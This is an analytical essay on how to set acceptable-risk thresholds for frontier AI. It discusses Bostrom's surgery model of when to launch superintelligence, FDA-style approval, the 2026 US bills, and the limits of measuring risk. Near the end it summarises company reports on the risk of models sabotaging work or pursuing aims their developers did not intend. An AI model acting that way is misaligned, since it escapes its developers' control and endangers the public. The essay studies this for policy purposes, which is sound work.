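A risk threshold is a limit on the probability of a harm of a given size. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which require extra safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. Capabilities are easier to test than risks, but a capability threshold doesn't measure how likely a disaster is, so two companies with similar-sounding policies may be accepting very different risks.

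Koessler and colleagues want companies to choose risk thresholds first and use them to decide which capabilities call for safeguards. Setting a threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterward that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. But the threshold also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, which would be easy because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that risk thresholds inform decisions without determining them. They also think governments should ideally set the thresholds, because the public bears the risk.

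Companies increasingly estimate marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds to some baseline, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they choose different baselines. If the baseline includes competitors' dangerous models, each company can argue that its own model adds little risk, and the total risk can keep growing.

The risks allowed for single models can add up in a similar way. If a regulator allowed each new model a 1 in 15,000 chance of causing extinction and companies released ten a year, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1,500 a year. The FDA can judge each drug separately, but for a harm that could happen only once, the total risk matters more than the risk from any one product.

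Little has changed since Koessler and colleagues wrote. The *Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls risk thresholds "currently challenging to implement". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one company 0 percent on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers. The company had defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but had not given a probability for any specific risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) found that companies' thresholds were still largely qualitative in September 2026.

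*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn the companies' wording into numbers. For deliberate misuse, it multiplies the number of attacks a year by the chance that each succeeds and the harm each success does. Suppose criminals attempt 100 cyberattacks a year, 1 percent succeed, and each success costs $50 million. The expected harm is $50 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of attacks and the success rate, the expected harm would rise to $200 million a year, $150 million of it due to AI.

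The method works only with reasonable inputs. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues had data on overall losses but chose many of the other values themselves as illustrations. For biological weapons, they judged the evidence too thin to set any limit. For AI that automates AI research, which could worsen several other dangers including loss of control, they did not estimate harm and instead proposed watching for a jump in the rate of AI progress. The method therefore gives no usable number for the disasters that could kill the most people.

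### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues from medicine to AI without using medicine's death toll. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die immediately from an operation but will die before long without one. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects that a superintelligence under human control could cure diseases and reverse aging. If so, refusing to build it would also be dangerous.

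Bostrom is a philosopher best known for warning about human extinction, so many readers found the paper surprising. Its simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. It uses these quantities:

- *x* is the chance that launching kills everyone immediately.
- *m*₀ is the yearly death rate without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch.
- *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after a successful launch.

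If the same fraction *m* of people dies every year, the average person has 1/*m* years left. Weighted by quality, life without superintelligence is therefore worth *q*₀/*m*₀. A launch succeeds with probability 1 − *x* and is then worth *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching gives people more quality-adjusted life on average if

(1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁ > *q*₀/*m*₀

Dividing both sides by *q*₁/*m*₁ and rearranging gives Bostrom's condition:

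*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Bostrom assumes people now have about 40 years left on average, so *m*₀ is 1/40. If medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, so *m*₁ is 1/1,400. With no change in quality, the limit on *x* is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 percent. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 percent.

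| Life expectancy after success | Highest worthwhile risk, same quality of life | Highest worthwhile risk, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |

The algebra is correct, and Bostrom is right to count benefits. The FDA does the same when it approves a drug that kills some patients but helps many more. But the 97 percent comes almost entirely from the assumed 1,400 years. A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 years people would give up.

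### Waiting for a safer operation

A patient can sometimes postpone surgery until a safer technique is available. Bostrom's next model allows for a similar delay in launching AI by assuming that safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people the AI might have saved die in the meantime.

It is worth waiting as long as another year of research saves more expected life than the year's delay costs. In Bostrom's formula, that stops being true when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* is the rate of safety progress, expressed as a continuous rate. With 40 and 1,400 years as before, the formula gives these results:

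| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

A long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and pointless if progress is very slow. But even the safest launch in the table carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone, about 150 times a one-time risk of 1 in 15,000.

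The best launch date can change a lot with the assumptions. In the top row, where the starting risk is 50 percent, it is best to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, it is best to wait about 29 years. If life after success would also be twice as good, it is again best to launch immediately. Bostrom reports that such changes usually shift the best date without changing the general pattern of modest delays, but a planner would need to know which assumptions were right.

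The model probably also overestimates how many people would die during a short wait. Its constant death rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year. The real figure is about 0.8 percent, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are still fairly young. With that figure and risk falling 10 percent a year, the best time to stop waiting under the formula would be when the risk reached about 6 percent, not 19 percent. During a long wait, the real death rate would move closer to the model's as today's population aged.

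Bostrom's more detailed models separate the years before superintelligence is possible from a pause just before its release. Researchers might learn much more about safety once they could study the finished system, so a pause would be most useful then. He sums up the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that we should develop the technology quickly, then take months or a few years to make it safer.

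Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. Development might move to secret military projects or less careful countries, and a temporary ban might become permanent. These concerns are reasonable, but rushing could also leave competing companies with no time for the final pause. Bostrom himself notes that the leading developers are at most a few months apart, which limits how long any one of them could wait.

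### Who agreed to the operation?

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. A surgeon has to explain the risks to the patient, who can refuse. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban on superintelligence, so he suggests asking for the consent of a solid majority instead.

In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision may still want someone to analyze the trade-offs first. He argued that his calculations can inform the choice, whoever ought to make it. This is a fair defense of doing the calculations, but it also means that a favorable result wouldn't entitle a company to go ahead, just as a good prognosis doesn't entitle a surgeon to operate on someone who has refused.

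A majority vote would not fully solve the problem either. Bostrom points out that old and sick people have more to gain from an early launch of superintelligence than young and healthy people, who can wait longer. In medicine, each patient can accept or decline an operation, but everyone would have to live with the same decision about superintelligence.

Haggstrom also doubts that most people have the preferences the model assumes. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He gives no survey evidence for this, but researchers could test it with the same kind of choice experiment used with multiple sclerosis patients.

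Bostrom allows for some caution of this kind. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, although it would not change their expected number of years. If his simple model included the risk aversion in his later ones, the highest acceptable risk would fall from 97 to about 93 percent. Someone more cautious, who thought 1,400 years would be only twice as good as 40, would accept at most 50 percent.

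### What about people who don't exist yet?

Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. Haggstrom finds this especially odd because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that future generations matter enormously. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least 100 million human lives.

Leaving out future people has strange results. Bostrom notes that *x* can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. Under his simple condition, a 97 percent chance of killing everyone is therefore as acceptable as certainly killing 97 percent of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would let a surgeon kill 97 patients to give three others a very long life. Extinction would be even worse, because no one would be left to rebuild.

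Bostrom replied to critics that the simple model shows only when a launch would raise average life expectancy, not when the risk would be acceptable. He considers counting only existing people one reasonable part of a broader view, but not the right view overall. He also argued that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live in the distant future.

That last point is true, but it doesn't justify giving future people no weight. Governments also plan to store nuclear waste for centuries, and most people would surely think it mattered if the present generation were the last. Even a modest concern for later generations would favor waiting longer, because they would lose everything if the launch failed and relatively little if it came a few decades late.

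Haggstrom suspects that Bostrom has left himself the excuse that he was only exploring one point of view. The paper states that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. But the abstract presents the surgery comparison without that caveat, and a hurried reader could easily take the comparison as advice.

### Would the operation work?

When the FDA approved alteplase for strokes, it had results from a trial of 624 patients. Nobody has launched a superintelligence, so the chance of death and the benefit of success are both guesses. A surgeon who proposed an untested operation with a 50 percent chance of killing the patient would need much better evidence than a guess that it could work.

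The assumed benefit requires superintelligence to find a way to stop aging, the treatment to reach nearly everyone, and people to remain free enough to enjoy their extra years. Suppose a launch that doesn't kill everyone has only a 10 percent chance of leading to all this, and life expectancy otherwise stays at 40 years. The average after such a launch would be 176 years, and the highest risk worth taking would fall from 97 to 77 percent. That is still very high because the small chance of living 1,400 years accounts for 140 of the 176 years. The simple model also leaves out outcomes that could be worse than death, such as permanent oppression by whoever controlled the AI.

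Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom finds that a large drop in death rates would make it worth waiting longer to launch superintelligence. In the online discussion, he added that progress against aging has been slow, but that weaker AI might speed it up. If it did, people could get some of the benefit without taking the risk. Describing the choice as one between launching now and dying of old age would then be misleading, as a surgeon would mislead a patient by not mentioning a safer drug.

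Other calculations suggest limits much lower than 97 percent. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent. Binder was surprised that even this much could be justified, and warned that selfish decision-makers who valued their own survival would have reason to accept more. That is a good reason not to leave the decision to the people who expect to gain most from a launch.

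### Could the government approve AI as it approves drugs?

Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine in *An FDA for AI?* whether governments could approve frontier AI the way the FDA approves drugs. They find that simply copying the FDA's approach would suit AI badly in four respects.

An AI product is hard to define because a developer can update the model, connect it to new tools or let other companies build on it. An approval would have to specify which of these changes require a new review.

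The harms are also deeply uncertain. Drug reviewers often know roughly what could go wrong and can estimate how often it does, but reviewers of frontier AI may not know all the ways it could fail or have any sound basis for assigning probabilities. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and a larger trial would not necessarily remove it.

A drug mostly endangers the person who takes it, although the FDA also considers how opioids could harm others. A dangerous AI system could harm people who have never used it, so a trial that followed only its users could miss the most serious effects.

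Finally, one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third put it to use. A license for the first company would not control what the others did.

Approval for this kind of AI would also have to start before release. A drug company can't cause widespread side effects by making a new pill in its laboratory, but an AI developer might create serious risks by training a model or using it internally, before asking anyone for permission to sell it.

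Carpenter and Ezell do not reject the idea, and they expect that experience with other AI rules and better tests could help overcome some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable and argues for seriously considering approval, but only after the government has taken several preparatory steps. In any case, it would be worth keeping drug regulation's requirements that the developer produce the evidence and that someone outside the company review it, along with the regulator's power to refuse approval.

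### The American proposals of 2026

Several members of Congress now want the government to have that power. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework that included federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

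*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by early December. The SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the evaluation of advanced models, and each would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act comes closest to drug approval, because a developer would need a license before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues consider the FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive. Separately, the White House has given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

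A regulator with the power to block "dangerous" models would still have to decide how much danger is too much. One person might set the limit at a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe and another at 1 in a million. Drug law leaves a similar judgment to the FDA, but the FDA can usually compare deaths with recoveries in the same trial. An AI regulator could not make such a comparison for extinction.

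Existing state laws don't set a tolerated probability of catastrophe either. As Anterola and colleagues describe them, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. That definition puts an accident that kills 51 people in the same category as one that kills everyone. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), no major jurisdiction had decided on acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI by April. The paper calls for public deliberation to set them, because AI lacks the kind of long accident record that aviation's limits are based on.

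### How well can anyone measure the risk?

A numerical limit would be useful only if someone could tell whether a model met it, and no one can learn that from experience. By the rule of three, showing that the yearly chance of a catastrophe was below 1 in 15,000 would take about 45,000 years without one. Airlines can gather millions of flight hours in a year because thousands of aircraft fly at once, but for a catastrophe that would harm everyone, each year adds only one year of evidence.

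Evaluators therefore have to estimate the risk in parts, such as whether a model could cause a catastrophe, whether it would try, and whether the safeguards would fail to stop it. If the probability of each was 10 percent, given the ones before, the overall risk would be 1 in 1,000. But if each figure could be three times too high or too low, the true risk could be anywhere from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 37, which covers the entire range of risk that medicine tolerates.

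Direct tests have similar limits. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe passes each safety test 90 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent chance passes 80 percent of the time. Such tests can identify a terrible system, but they can't reliably distinguish between these two. Distinguishing a risk of 1 in 15,000 from 1 in a million would be far harder.

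Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed assessments, and it states its main conclusions in words. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe to be "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's August 2026 report is 186 pages long. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, it covers misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons, but has a formal risk model only for misalignment. Anthropic rated the misalignment risk as low, up from very low in February, but noted that the evidence could still plausibly support a rating of very low.

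METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has checked some of this work with access to unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. This doesn't mean that the risk was high.

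A rating also applies only to the models that the company assessed. The next model may be more capable, whereas a drug doesn't grow stronger after its trials. A "low" risk rating could mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. A regulator who adopted medicine's rate as the limit for AI currently couldn't reliably tell whether any frontier model exceeded it.
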